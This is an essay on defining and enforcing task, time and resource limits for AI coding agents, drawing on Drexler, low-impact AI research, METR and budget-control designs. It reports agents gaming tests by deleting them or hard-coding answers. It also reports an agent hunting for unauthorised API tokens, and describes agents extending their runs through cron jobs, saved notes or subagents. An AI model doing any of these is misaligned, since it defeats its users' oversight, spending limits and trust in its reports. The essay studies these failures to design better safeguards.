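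OpenAI's *Model Spec* also says the user and the model should share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. It suggests recording this in a fixed format, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. The model must stay within the agreed scope even if stepping outside seems to be in the user's interest. The document states this limit, but OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document. However, software outside the model can enforce limits recorded in fixed fields much more easily than limits described in a paragraph of instructions.

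### The deleted test, the outside fault and the missing key

Suppose an agent makes the checkout suite pass by deleting the failing test. A program that only runs the suite will report success. The user can prevent this by making the test files read-only, which puts the deletion outside the agent's permitted actions. A stronger option is to save a copy of the tests somewhere the agent cannot reach and judge the final code against that copy. The agent is then done when the code passes every test in *T*₀, the set of tests as they stood before the run, regardless of any changes to the agent's working copy.

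This still does not stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. A reviewer would probably notice this, but might miss it if hurried. Sometimes the test itself is wrong, for example because it expects last year's tax rate. The agent should then report the error and leave the test unchanged, because changing it would move the finish line, which only the party named in the limits may do.

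The fault may lie in a payment library outside the permitted files rather than in the checkout code. The agent could edit the library, but that would be a violation even if the edit were perfect. It could work around the fault inside the checkout code, which is allowed but may leave an ugly patch for someone else to maintain. It could also stop and explain the problem. The *Model Spec* favours asking, both when a task is impossible within the agreed scope and when a wider scope would give a substantially better result.

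An agent that stops at this point has stayed within its limits without finishing the job. If the user then adds the library to the permitted files, the agent has a new task with new limits. The task remains limited as long as a person, not the agent, made the change.

The fix might also need a credential that nobody has given the agent. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an agent that hit an authentication error and, instead of asking for access, searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other API tokens, which are keys that let a program act on an account. An agent that finds a token may be able to use it, but finding it doesn't give the agent permission, and the owner may have issued it for another purpose, with far wider powers than the task requires.

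Under Qu and colleagues' definition, the search is already a breach if it reaches a place on the sensitive list, even though it changes nothing. A monitor can therefore stop the run before the agent uses the key. Running the agent in an environment that contains no keys beyond those it needs is safer still.

### Side effects and the idea of low impact

Permitted actions can have unwanted effects. An agent may have permission to run the checkout tests, and the tests may write to a shared database or send a real confirmation email. The *Model Spec* lists a broad range of side effects: purchases, emails, deleted files, changes to outside documents, wider permissions and the use of subagents. It also notes that even generating text takes the user's time and money. OpenAI wants models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, the model should reduce the risk, for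 example by making a backup or doing a trial run that changes nothing.

A list of forbidden effects will always have gaps. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Drexler, looked for a general measure that would not need such a list. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI a score of

*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. They cap *u* but not *R*, so that no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

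To measure impact, they compare the world in which someone switched the AI on, *X*, with the world in which nobody did, ¬*X*. Everything the AI does moves some atoms, so they describe each world by the values of a great many unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Write *V* for one possible combination of values. One of their measures is then

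*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|,

the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination. They think this would take millions or even billions of variables. The hope is that a powerful AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

On its own, this measure would also penalise the AI for doing its job, so Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the intended output. They compare a world where the AI produced a message with one where a random generator happened to produce the same message. Any difference between the two worlds must come from something other than the message. They stress that this does not make the message itself safe.

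The same comparison gives a practical definition of a coding agent's side effects. They are any differences between the project the agent leaves behind and a fresh copy into which a person has typed exactly the same patch. Software can check the files by restoring the snapshot from before the run, applying the patch and listing how the result differs from the agent's copy. The patch itself still needs a review, just as the message did.

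Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge problems with their proposal, several of which also apply here. Nobody knows the right value of μ. If developers start with a very high value and lower it gradually, the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then jump straight to dangerous behaviour. A coding agent's user can avoid this by setting a fixed limit instead of a penalty, for example by allowing no changes outside one directory. Since every run leaves some trace, the rule also needs a short list of exceptions for things like logs and temporary files.

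Many low-impact systems can also have a large impact together. An agent that leaves one unused account behind in each run will have left a hundred after a hundred runs, though each run might pass a check on its own. So someone has to compare the state before the first run with the state after the last.

Comparing snapshots of the project also misses effects outside the machine, such as an email the agent sent or a record it changed in a remote database. The user has to block such actions beforehand or require approval for them. Even on the machine, a log of shell commands is incomplete, because agents read and edit files through built-in tools that bypass the shell. Qu and colleagues therefore had to combine such a log with the agent's own record of events.

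Citing Armstrong's work on low impact, Drexler also suggests that AI systems could learn from books, news and court records which effects people regard as important, and then avoid causing those unintentionally. This would help because counts of changed files or lines don't measure importance. A one-line change can disable payments, while changing a thousand lines of comments does no harm.

### How much someone has to write down

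So far the definition of a limited task has relied heavily on written rules, but Drexler's translation system keeps to its task without a formal specification. Drexler extends the claim to medicine, starting with a worry from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those instructions don't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

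Drexler replies that cancer research, like other large projects, would break up into separate jobs for different systems. Human oversight is also part of the work, since laws and institutional rules require it. He thinks developers could align systems with these jobs much as they did with translation, although he says only that this property "may generalize quite widely". He also expects approval criteria to be fairly simple for self-driving cars and possibly intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

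Yudkowsky also favours limited tasks, but he expects their limits to be very hard to convey. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope, and contrasts it with a "Sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. A task-directed AI can ask its user questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Describing a safe way to do one task may also be easier than describing everything that people value. Yudkowsky thinks all this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The open problems Arbital lists include how to identify the intended task and how to keep side effects small.

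In the comments on that article, Yudkowsky debated the point with Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI with human feedback. Christiano doubted that anyone could write an instruction like "do no harm" that works without predicting what the user would call harm. An AI that could predict this would not need to ask about every decision, and he thought asking that often would soon become impractical anyway. Yudkowsky thought it would be far easier to specify a cruder rule, under which the AI avoids unnecessary effects of any kind and reports the large ones it expects. The AI would avoid some harmless effects and ask some needless questions, but the user could check its plans.

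Christiano thought most errors in the predictions would be harmless, because an AI does not need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user would object to being killed. Yudkowsky doubted that a system under strong pressure to find approved plans would avoid the rare plan that people approve by mistake.

Today's coding agents use both approaches. An approval rule that denies a command is a crude written limit, while a model that reviews actions on the user's behalf is closer to Christiano's approach of predicting what the user would approve of. Reviewing by prediction may well produce better behaviour, since it can catch a harmful action that nobody thought to list. But an outsider reading a log can more easily check whether a file was on a list than whether the user would have approved of the edit.

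The conflict with Drexler is therefore smaller than it looks. He is mainly concerned with how a system comes to stick to its task, and a system might do that with nothing written down. But an outsider who wants to confirm that it did so needs a written description to compare with the log. A partial description is enough if it includes a test for completion, a list of permitted places and accounts, and a rule on what must stay the same. It doesn't have to define good code, just as Drexler's developers didn't have to define good translation.

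Writing down the scope can also change what the agent does. When Qu and colleagues removed the written scope from otherwise identical prompts, the share of Claude Code's runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The *Model Spec* warns, however, that a very narrow scope leads to constant requests for confirmation, and users may then get into the habit of approving everything.

### Task lines for the checkout job

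The checkout job still needs a definition of the public API's "behaviour" that a program can apply. As a reasonable substitute, the user can send the API a fixed set of requests before and after the run and compare the responses. This comparison will miss any change that those requests do not reveal, so the set should include the requests that other programs depend on most.

The lines below assume that the tests use a stand-in for the payment provider, so the agent needs neither network access nor a real account. The last line is only a stated limit, because no software can force an agent to write an honest report.

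| Part of the task | Limit | What upholds it | Evidence after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Every checkout test, as saved before the run, passes on the final code | A program outside the agent's reach runs the saved tests | Test results |
| Public API | The fixed set of requests gets the same responses as before | The same program compares responses, and the user reviews any difference | Both sets of responses |
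| Files | The agent may read the project and edit only the checkout service; it may not edit tests | Sandbox | Log of reads and edits, including blocked ones |
| Commands | Search tools and the test command, with fixed options | Approval rule that denies everything else | Log of commands, including blocked ones |
| Network and accounts | No connections and no credentials | Sandbox without network access or stored keys | Log of blocked connections and a list of the keys present |
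| Side effects | Nothing differs from the starting snapshot except the patch, logs and temporary test files | The agent works in a disposable copy, and the user keeps only the patch | Comparison with the snapshot |
| If blocked | The agent stops and reports the cause, what it tried and what access it would need | Instruction in the prompt; only the user can widen the task | Closing message, checked against the log |

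## Limits on time: runs, sessions and effects that last longer

A time limit on a coding agent could apply to at least four quantities. *Clock time* is how long a run takes from start to finish. *Computing time* is the part of the run in which the model is producing text, excluding waits for commands, tests and people. *Session life* is how long a conversation and its saved state remain available for further runs. The *schedule period* is how long new runs keep starting automatically, for example every night until Christmas. Drexler's phrase "bounded time" doesn't specify which of these is limited. The distinction hardly matters for his translation system, which computes for about as long as each call lasts and then has nothing left to do.

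For a coding agent, these quantities can differ by days. *I did not ask Codex to "build my app"* (mzidan000, 2026) gives timings for rebuilding MatchDay, a website that plans trips to football matches. The developer opened the first session on July 13 and used it for more than four days, until a dropped connection forced a move to a new one. The developer restarted the Goal in the new session, and Codex completed it 25 hours and 56 minutes later by the clock. Codex's own tracker counted 20 hours and 8 minutes. Computing time must have been shorter than that, because the tracker's figure includes tool calls, test runs and some of the developer's steering.

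Measured by the tracker, a 21-hour limit would therefore have let Codex finish with 52 minutes to spare, but measured by the user's watch, it would have cut off the work almost five hours before the end. If the developer had also scheduled a five-minute check of the live site every night for a year, this would have added only about 30 hours of clock time, but the agent would have kept returning to the site for the whole year.

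A single tool call can be timed in more than one way. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of Claude and Codex traces at the University of Washington, has timings for about 338,000 Codex tool calls. The calls took 598.6 hours from end to end, while the tools' internal work took 470.1 hours. For the tool that runs commands, about two-thirds of the end-to-end time fell outside that internal work. Anyone who checks a time limit therefore needs to know which events mark the start and end of the measurement.

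Clock time is the best basis for a deadline. Users can measure it without access to the model provider's computers, and it keeps increasing while a command hangs, when computing time stops. Computing time is closer to a resource, like tokens. Session life and the schedule period need their own limits, because a deadline on each run doesn't limit either of them.

### Why a 27-hour time horizon is not a 27-hour run

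METR's time horizon, which is easily confused with all four quantities, measures how difficult a task an AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

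The hours in a time horizon are human hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the standard method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve for each AI, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^β),

where *h* is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *h* = *H*. The agent's own running time does not appear anywhere in it.

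Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the model's provider and the agent's setup. At five times human speed, an agent would take less than five and a half hours to do a task that takes a person 27 hours. METR also limits the time and tokens for each attempt, so how long the longest attempts last depends partly on those limits.

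A long run doesn't show a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but an agent that solved them one after another, at ten minutes each, would run for almost a week. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours that used about 13 million tokens, and links it to a shift in agentic coding towards "time horizon". The 25 hours are close to METR's figure of 27 hours, but they measure how long Codex ran, not its time horizon. For the same reason, the 42-hour refactoring run in *Running a Codex Agent for 42h* does not put Codex ahead of METR's figure.

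The horizon values are also imprecise. A January note for METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AIs and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

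If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year. An hour that once allowed an agent to fix a small bug may then be enough to rewrite the payment system. Deadlines will therefore become a weaker limit on how much an agent can change, and limits on actions and side effects will matter more.

### A deadline and a rule on what remains

An agent's work is limited in time if software outside the model ends the run at a deadline, and a rule fixed beforehand gives a list, *R*, of what may remain afterwards. If the run starts at time *t*₀ with an allowance *D*, the software must have stopped every process the run started by *t*₀ + *D*. Nothing the run created may start new work later, and every change that remains must be in *R*. The rule on what remains goes beyond Drexler's wording, but without it the deadline would achieve little, because an agent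 could quickly schedule work for long after the run ends.

A deadline in the prompt is a weak substitute for an enforced time limit. Stark (2026), in *Quick Tip*, complained that Claude Code mistook ten minutes for eight hours. After Stark told it to check the server's clock, it worked for 39 minutes on what had been a quick task. This is only one user's anecdote, but it shows why the model should not be relied on to track time. Giving the model the right time doesn't enforce a limit either. According to gu-log (2026), Codex's Goals show the model how many seconds it has spent, but the optional budget is in tokens.

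Time limits should also count elapsed time, so that changing the computer's clock neither shortens nor extends them. OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement* documents a program that runs Codex inside its own harness and limits startup and control requests in this way. It also describes a deadline that makes a caller stop waiting without closing the program that is starting up. This is sensible when other callers may need the program, but a "timed out" log entry may then mean only that a caller stopped waiting.

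The deadline must also still apply after a restart. *Goal Mode* (2026) says a Codex Goal can continue after the user closes the terminal or reboots the machine. If the hour started again each time the agent resumed, an agent with a one-hour deadline could work all week. Token budgets raise the same problem. Pinggy's *Claude Code /loop vs Codex /goal for long-horizon AI coding tasks* (2026) explains that in both Claude Code and Codex, the harness can start the next run by itself. The clock should keep running in that case too.

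It is harder to decide whether a time limit should include time spent waiting for a person. Suppose an agent asks for permission at 11 pm and the user is asleep. If the clock keeps running, the run may end before the agent can finish a useful job. Stopping the clock would let the agent keep its access all night, and it might resume in a project that a colleague has since changed. It seems better to let the run expire, since the user can start another in the morning.

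A hard stop can also leave work damaged or half-finished. After the connection dropped during the MatchDay job, Codex found that its temporary working copy was missing 36 tracked paths and its link to the version history, although the four unfinished source files had survived. Whatever caused that damage, killing an agent halfway through a change to a live database could do more. The harness should therefore warn the agent a few minutes before the deadline, so that it can save its work and write a report, and must stop it at the deadline whether or not it responds.

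### Processes, schedules and merged code

Suppose the agent starts a local copy of the shop to test the checkout, then sends its closing message. The run is over, but the copy is still using memory and may be accepting connections, which breaks the rule unless the copy is in *R*. Finding leftover processes can be difficult because a program can detach itself from the one that started it. If the agent works in a container, the software can destroy the container and everything running in it. A user who asked for a test server would want it to keep running. The server would then be part of the result and should be in *R* with its own end date.

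A scheduled job is easier to miss because the agent may have no processes left when the deadline passes, and software that only kills processes will leave the job in place. On many computers, an agent can schedule a command to run every night by adding one line to the settings of a program called cron. If that command restarts the agent, the agent has given itself more time, which only the named party is allowed to grant.

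A user can also create a schedule, and each of its runs may be limited in time. The whole series is limited only if the schedule has an end date. If runs start every *I* minutes during a period of *P* minutes, and none may last longer than *D* minutes, their total clock time is at most about

(*P*/*I*) × *D*.

A check that runs every ten minutes from midnight to 9 am, with a five-minute deadline for each run, makes 54 runs a day and takes at most four and a half hours. If the schedule has no end date, the total running time has no limit, however short each run is.

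Comparing the machine's scheduled jobs before and after a run will reveal any that the agent added there. It won't reveal a job the agent created on an outside service, such as a cloud account that can start programs at set times. Denying the agent access to that account is better protection than searching for the job afterwards.

Code merged into the main version of a program is supposed to last. The corrected checkout, for example, may take payments for years. A rule against all later effects would forbid nearly all useful programming, as well as translation, since translated books also remain in use. The time limit should therefore cover the agent's activity and anything it leaves running or scheduled, but not every consequence of its work.

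If an agent's patch adds a nightly job to the shop, the job starts only after someone merges and deploys the code. By then the run has ended, and no deadline applies to the job. A reviewer has to notice it, so merging should require a person's approval even when the agent may edit the code freely. In the MatchDay project, Codex put the new version online itself after backing up the database and testing the release. The site stayed up after the Goal ended, as intended, but the developer had reserved the decision to publish.

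### Notes saved for later sessions

Saved notes are harder to judge, because they have no effect when a run ends but can change the next one. Drexler argues that the distinct role of physical memory in digital systems allows "a clean separation of episodic task performance from cumulative learning". An episode is one performance of a task, and cumulative learning is what carries over to later ones. For example, a translation system can translate a million documents without remembering any of them.

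Many users want coding agents to remember. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping one long-lived thread for an important piece of work, where context, preferences and old decisions accumulate. To see what this does to Drexler's separation, let *q*ₙ be the task for run *n*, *w*ₙ the state of the project and *m*ₙ the saved notes. If the model and harness stay the same, and we ignore randomness, each run works like a function

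(*w*ₙ₊₁, *m*ₙ₊₁) = *F*(*q*ₙ, *w*ₙ, *m*ₙ).

The user controls what the agent remembers if they leave *m*ₙ empty or choose its contents. But if the harness automatically loads whatever the previous run wrote, the agent controls part of its own future input.

There is a good case that such memory breaks the time limit. Unlike Drexler's translation system, an agent with notes can prepare something in one run and use it in another, so a job too long for any single deadline can continue over many runs. In the MatchDay project, the interrupted session left a handoff that listed the unfinished files, a failing test and the next safe command. The new session started less than four minutes after the interruption, checked the handoff against the project, repaired the working copy and continued from the same point. The developer wanted the work to continue, but if the interruption had been a deadline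 meant to end the job, the notes would have helped the agent continue past it.

Notes also weaken the safeguard that Drexler saw in restricting the information a system receives. An agent that keeps notes may bring information from an earlier job, such as a customer's details or the location of a password, into a later one that doesn't need it.

There is also a fairly strong case that saved memory doesn't break the limit. Unlike a cron entry, a note cannot start a run. The run that wrote it has ended, and the note has no effect until someone or something starts another run and the harness loads it. Notes in ordinary files are also separate from the model, so the user can read, correct or delete them, and developers still decide whether the model itself learns anything. Drexler did not object to learning from experience, and expected developers to pool the experience of many deployed systems.

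Even without notes, the next agent will learn from the project's code, comments and version history. A ban on everything that might inform a later run would therefore forbid the result the user asked for.

Notes seem to leave the time limit on each run intact, but they can remove the limit on the series of runs. If a user gives every run a one-hour deadline but lets each run load the previous run's notes and start the next run, the agent may work indefinitely, so the series needs its own end date. Notes are compatible with separate episodes if they are in *R*, a person can read them, and a later run loads them only when the user chooses.

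An outsider can check whether the episodes are separate by repeating a later task several times from the same project snapshot, with and without the notes. If the agent behaves very differently without the notes, it was relying on them for part of the job.

### Time lines for the checkout job

Suppose the checkout tests take three minutes. A one-hour deadline leaves room for ten full test runs and half an hour for everything else. If an hour is too short, the user can read the agent's report and decide whether to start another run. The final check needs its own time limit, because the agent's patch might contain a loop that never ends.

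| Part of the time limit | Limit | What upholds it | Evidence after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One hour by the clock, including tests and waits for approval; resuming does not restart it | Software outside the container destroys the container | Start and stop times |
| Warning | The agent gets five minutes' notice to save its work and report | The harness sends the notice; the stop does not depend on the agent's response | Time of the notice and closing message |
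| Final check | 15 minutes for the saved tests and API requests | The checking program's own timeout | The checking program's log |
| Session | It ends with the run | The harness deletes the saved state after copying the log | Record of the deletion |
| Processes and schedules | None may remain | Destroying the container; the agent has no outside accounts | List of processes and scheduled jobs on the machine |
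| Notes | One handover note if the job is unfinished | Only the user can give it to a later run | The note and the later run's prompt |
| Merging | Only the user may merge the patch | The agent has no credentials for the shared project | Version history |

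## Limits on resources: tokens, money and additional agents

A one-hour deadline does not limit a run's cost, because an agent can start thirty others that work during the same hour. Drexler's phrase does not specify which resources it covers. For a coding agent, they include at least tokens, money, computing power, additional agents, and outside services that the agent obtains with the user's credentials.

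### What a run consumes

The amount of work that a limit of 2 million tokens allows depends on which tokens it counts. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so if each step adds 1,000 tokens, a limit on all tokens sent ends the run after 62 steps, while a limit on new tokens alone allows 2,000. Tokens also differ in price. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, input that the model reads from a cache costs less than ordinary input, but storing it there costs more.

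All of these can be measured in money. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap for agents that run on the company's own platform. The total counted toward the cap is the sum of charges for tokens at each model's list price, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at $0.08 an hour. Avilla (2026) points out in *Budgets*, a worked example for developers, that anyone with the usage record and the public price list can reproduce the token cost.

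Limiting the number of steps is a poor substitute for limiting spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested three agent frameworks that limit steps and compared their spending with a cap of about half a cent. On one provider's model, spending reached 1,395% of the cap. The low cap partly explains the high percentage, but the problem is general because a step has no fixed price.

The agent's commands also use the resources of the machine they run on. A command of a few dozen tokens can keep every processor busy for an hour. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore has separate budgets for processor time, memory, and the amount of data that agents read and write.

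Outside services are the easiest to overlook. An agent with a key to the user's cloud account can rent a server, and the charge appears on the cloud bill while the token count stays the same. With a key to another company's model, it can pass work to an AI that its own harness doesn't meter. A token cap covers neither, but the user can withhold the keys or set a spending limit on each account. Money left in the budget doesn't give the agent permission to rent anything. In *Agent libOS*, a budget limits how much permitted work may run but cannot authorise the work.

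Additional agents usually multiply token consumption, but they can also reduce it. If each step resends the conversation so far, a hundred steps of 1,000 tokens in one conversation send about 5 million tokens. Four agents that each take 25 of those steps in a fresh conversation send 1.3 million in total. Banning subagents could therefore make a large job more expensive, so it makes more sense to limit the agents' combined use.

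### One total for everything the run starts

An agent's resources are limited if software outside the model enforces one total for each resource, fixed before the run, that covers everything the run starts. This includes subagents, their own subagents, repeated attempts, and work that continues after a pause. If *B*ᵣ is the total for resource *r*, and agent *j* uses *c*ⱼᵣ of it, then at all times

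Σⱼ *c*ⱼᵣ ≤ *B*ᵣ,

where the sum includes every agent in the run. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law.

Suppose instead that each agent has its own cap of 2 million tokens. The main agent starts five subagents, and each of those starts five more. That makes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents, which may together use 62 million tokens without any of them exceeding its cap. If the last 25 each start five more, there are 156 agents, which may use 312 million tokens. With a shared pool, the total stays at 2 million however many agents there are.

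Software can also enforce the total by splitting it among agents. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a program library of the same name, in which an agent that hands over work must give up part of its own allowance, so two agents can't spend the same tokens. If a parent agent's allowance of something is limited, its subagent's must be too. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 2 million tokens could hand over minus 1 million and be left with 3 million. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next version, but it shows why someone should try to break a limit before relying on it.

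When a budget is split, one agent may run out while another has tokens to spare. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget at the start and returning whatever agents leave unused to a common pool. They report no violations of the conservation law in 50 trials, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. One agent still overran its own budget by 40%.

In *Agent libOS*, the resources an agent uses count against its own limit and the limit of every agent above it. A subagent can therefore have a small limit, and its use still reduces what remains for the whole run.

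### Several agents spending at once

Agents that share a budget can overspend it if they check it at the same moment. Khan gave three agents a joint budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and had each agent make one call that cost 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials. It never happened when the software let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share, or when it split the budget beforehand. Khan set the model to behave almost identically each time, so the trials show how the fault works but not how common it is.

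To prevent this, the harness can extend the earlier rule for a single call to several at once. It starts a new call only if

*c* + Σⱼ *m*ⱼ ≤ *B*,

where *c* is what the run has used so far, *m*ⱼ is the most that call *j* could use, and the sum includes the new call and all calls still in progress. When a call ends, the harness replaces the reserved amount with the actual one.

Anthropic's hosted agents share one budget per session. Before starting each request, the platform checks only whether the session has already reached that budget. Requests in progress still finish, so Anthropic warns that the total can exceed the budget by up to one request per agent. Under the same rule, if 31 agents sharing a budget of 2 million tokens each started a 100,000-token request just before the budget ran out, the total would reach about 5.1 million tokens.

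Strict reservation can also refuse calls that the budget would have covered. The default setting in Khan's own software reserved four to six times what calls actually cost. Reservation also requires a known maximum for each call. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers may charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual limit on a reply's length doesn't cover. For these models, the maximum has to come from the provider's own controls on reasoning.

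### Resuming a run and raising its cap

An agent capped at 2 million tokens can use 8 million if someone resumes it three times with a fresh allowance each time, and all 31 agents together can use 248 million this way. Earlier use must therefore still count toward the cap when an agent resumes. This is not always the default. Anthropic notes that in the software kit for building programs on Claude Code, spending from before a session resumed does not count against the dollar cap.

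The hosted agents do keep a running total of their spending. When a session reaches its budget, it pauses with its files and conversation intact and accepts no new work until someone raises or removes the cap. In Avilla's example, an agent writing a market report had a cap of 10 cents, deliberately set too low. It stopped at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before it had written the report. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent finished at $1.83.

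Raising the cap was reasonable there because a person decided to do it and the final cost was still small. An outsider can confirm this only if the log records the original cap, every increase and who approved each one. The agent must also have no access to the key that authorises an increase. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could decide whether to raise the cap when a session pauses. That program would need its own maximum, because otherwise the first cap would only determine how often the program has to approve an increase.

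A scheduled job needs a spending cap for the whole series of sessions, as well as an end date. Anthropic's hosted platform applies the cap to each scheduled session separately, so a job that runs every night with a $20 cap could spend about $7,300 in a year.

### Caps compared with costs

A cap stops an agent that has used too much, but it doesn't discourage waste below that point. Developers can do so by charging for resources while they optimise the system. Let *u* measure success at the task and *c* the resources used. Under a cap, developers look for the system with the highest *u* among those that satisfy *c* ≤ *B*. Under a cost, they look for the highest

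*u* − λ*c*,

where λ is the price of a unit of resources. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on impact has the same form, but tokens are much easier to count than effects on the world.

If the checkout job takes 500,000 tokens and the cap is 2 million, the agent could spend the other 1.5 million on something unrelated without lowering *u*. A penalty of λ per token would lower its score by 1.5 million × λ for that unrelated work, so training would favour agents that avoid it. A cap has a similar effect only when it is tight, because unrelated work then leaves too few tokens for the task.

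Drexler's safety argument relies on penalising resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. A limited task already gives a system no reason to aim at distant effects. With these penalties, stronger optimisation reduces both resource use and unintended effects, and may leave the system without the spare information and computation to devise perverse plans. Developers can choose λ, the weight on resource use, for this purpose, and it need not match the market price of computing.

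Penalising resource use works only while developers are optimising the system. If a user sets a cap in the harness, the model doesn't change, and if a user writes "tokens are expensive" in the prompt, that adds a stated limit. Developers of a general model can penalise holiday planning during a coding task, but they can't remove the model's ability to plan holidays, because other customers want it.

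A penalty for using resources also sets no maximum by itself. If success is worth 100 points and each million tokens subtracts one point, using another 9 million tokens to raise the chance of success by ten percentage points still gains a point on average. A very high penalty would also discourage useful work, such as running the tests again. Penalties during training are probably the better protection against off-task work, but the criterion requires a cap because outsiders can inspect one, while they can seldom inspect how a company trained its model.

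### Drexler's argument from competition

Drexler had a reason to expect limited resources without any such criterion. Drexler's argument has three premises:

1. Competing systems must deliver results in limited time and with limited resources.
2. Off-task abilities and activities use resources, through larger models, longer training or higher running costs.
3. Pressure to optimise tends to remove spending that does not improve the results.

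Competing systems will therefore use few resources on activities irrelevant to what their clients want. Drexler writes that such systems will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The first premise assumes that people value AI for the services it provides, and weigh the quality and reliability of those services against the time, money and effort needed to get them.

The premises are plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion than a limit on each run. Competition makes waste expensive but sets no maximum, because a client will pay for a very long run if the result is worth more than the bill. Competition also does little to prevent actions that use few resources, such as copying a password, because Drexler's conclusion rules out only activities that are both irrelevant and resource-intensive.

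Competitive pressure may also act only after someone has lost money. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning budgets, including one in which a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often overruns occur. The collection would also miss overruns that developers prevented. Still, the cases show that products can reach the market with faults that cause runaway spending.

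### Gwern's reply

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues instead that AIs which act on their own will outcompete "tool" AIs, which only produce answers for people to act on.

Part of the argument is that companies have a growing economic incentive to remove people from decisions, because the faster the software gets, the larger the share of the time people account for. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

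Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which outside resources to use. An agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources that person controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. For a coding agent, the corresponding plan might be to start several more copies of itself.

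Gwern summarises Drexler's report as predicting that narrow tools will win economically. This overstates their disagreement, since Drexler counts many agents as services. Gwern's argument is mainly about who decides how to use resources, and it doesn't show that the total must be unlimited. One of his examples is a neural network that spends more computation on the hard parts of a problem within a given budget. A shared pool works the same way, because the user fixes the total and the agent decides how to divide it.

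The argument casts doubt on how well competition can remove off-task work, because nobody can always identify such work in advance. An agent may find a bug by reading a file that seemed unrelated. The argument also suggests that companies will be under pressure to stop requiring a person to approve higher limits, since a company that lets software raise its agents' limits will finish jobs sooner than one that waits for a manager to approve the increase.

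### What current spending shows

OpenAI's researchers show how much AI people may use when they find it valuable. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median was just over $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026), so it roughly quadrupled in two months. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian news story *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

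When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If people value agents that highly, competition will encourage them to spend more on agents rather than keep their resource use small.

However, the figures don't refute Drexler's premises, because they add up many runs, each of which may have had a strict cap, and they don't show how much of the work was off-task. List prices are what customers pay, and OpenAI presumably pays less because it runs its own models. The figures also don't show that the money was well spent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

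Drexler is probably right that clients will resist paying for useless work, and Gwern is probably right that they will pay for more autonomy when it helps. Both can be true even if a particular run has no limit, so an outsider still has to check whether the run has a cap and what it covers.

### The complete checklist for the checkout job

For the checkout job, 2 million tokens is a reasonable total if it counts all input, cached or not. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the agent rereads the whole context every time, this total allows one agent about 60 steps, or more if subagents share the work. A separate limit in dollars is useful because the agent may use models with different prices.

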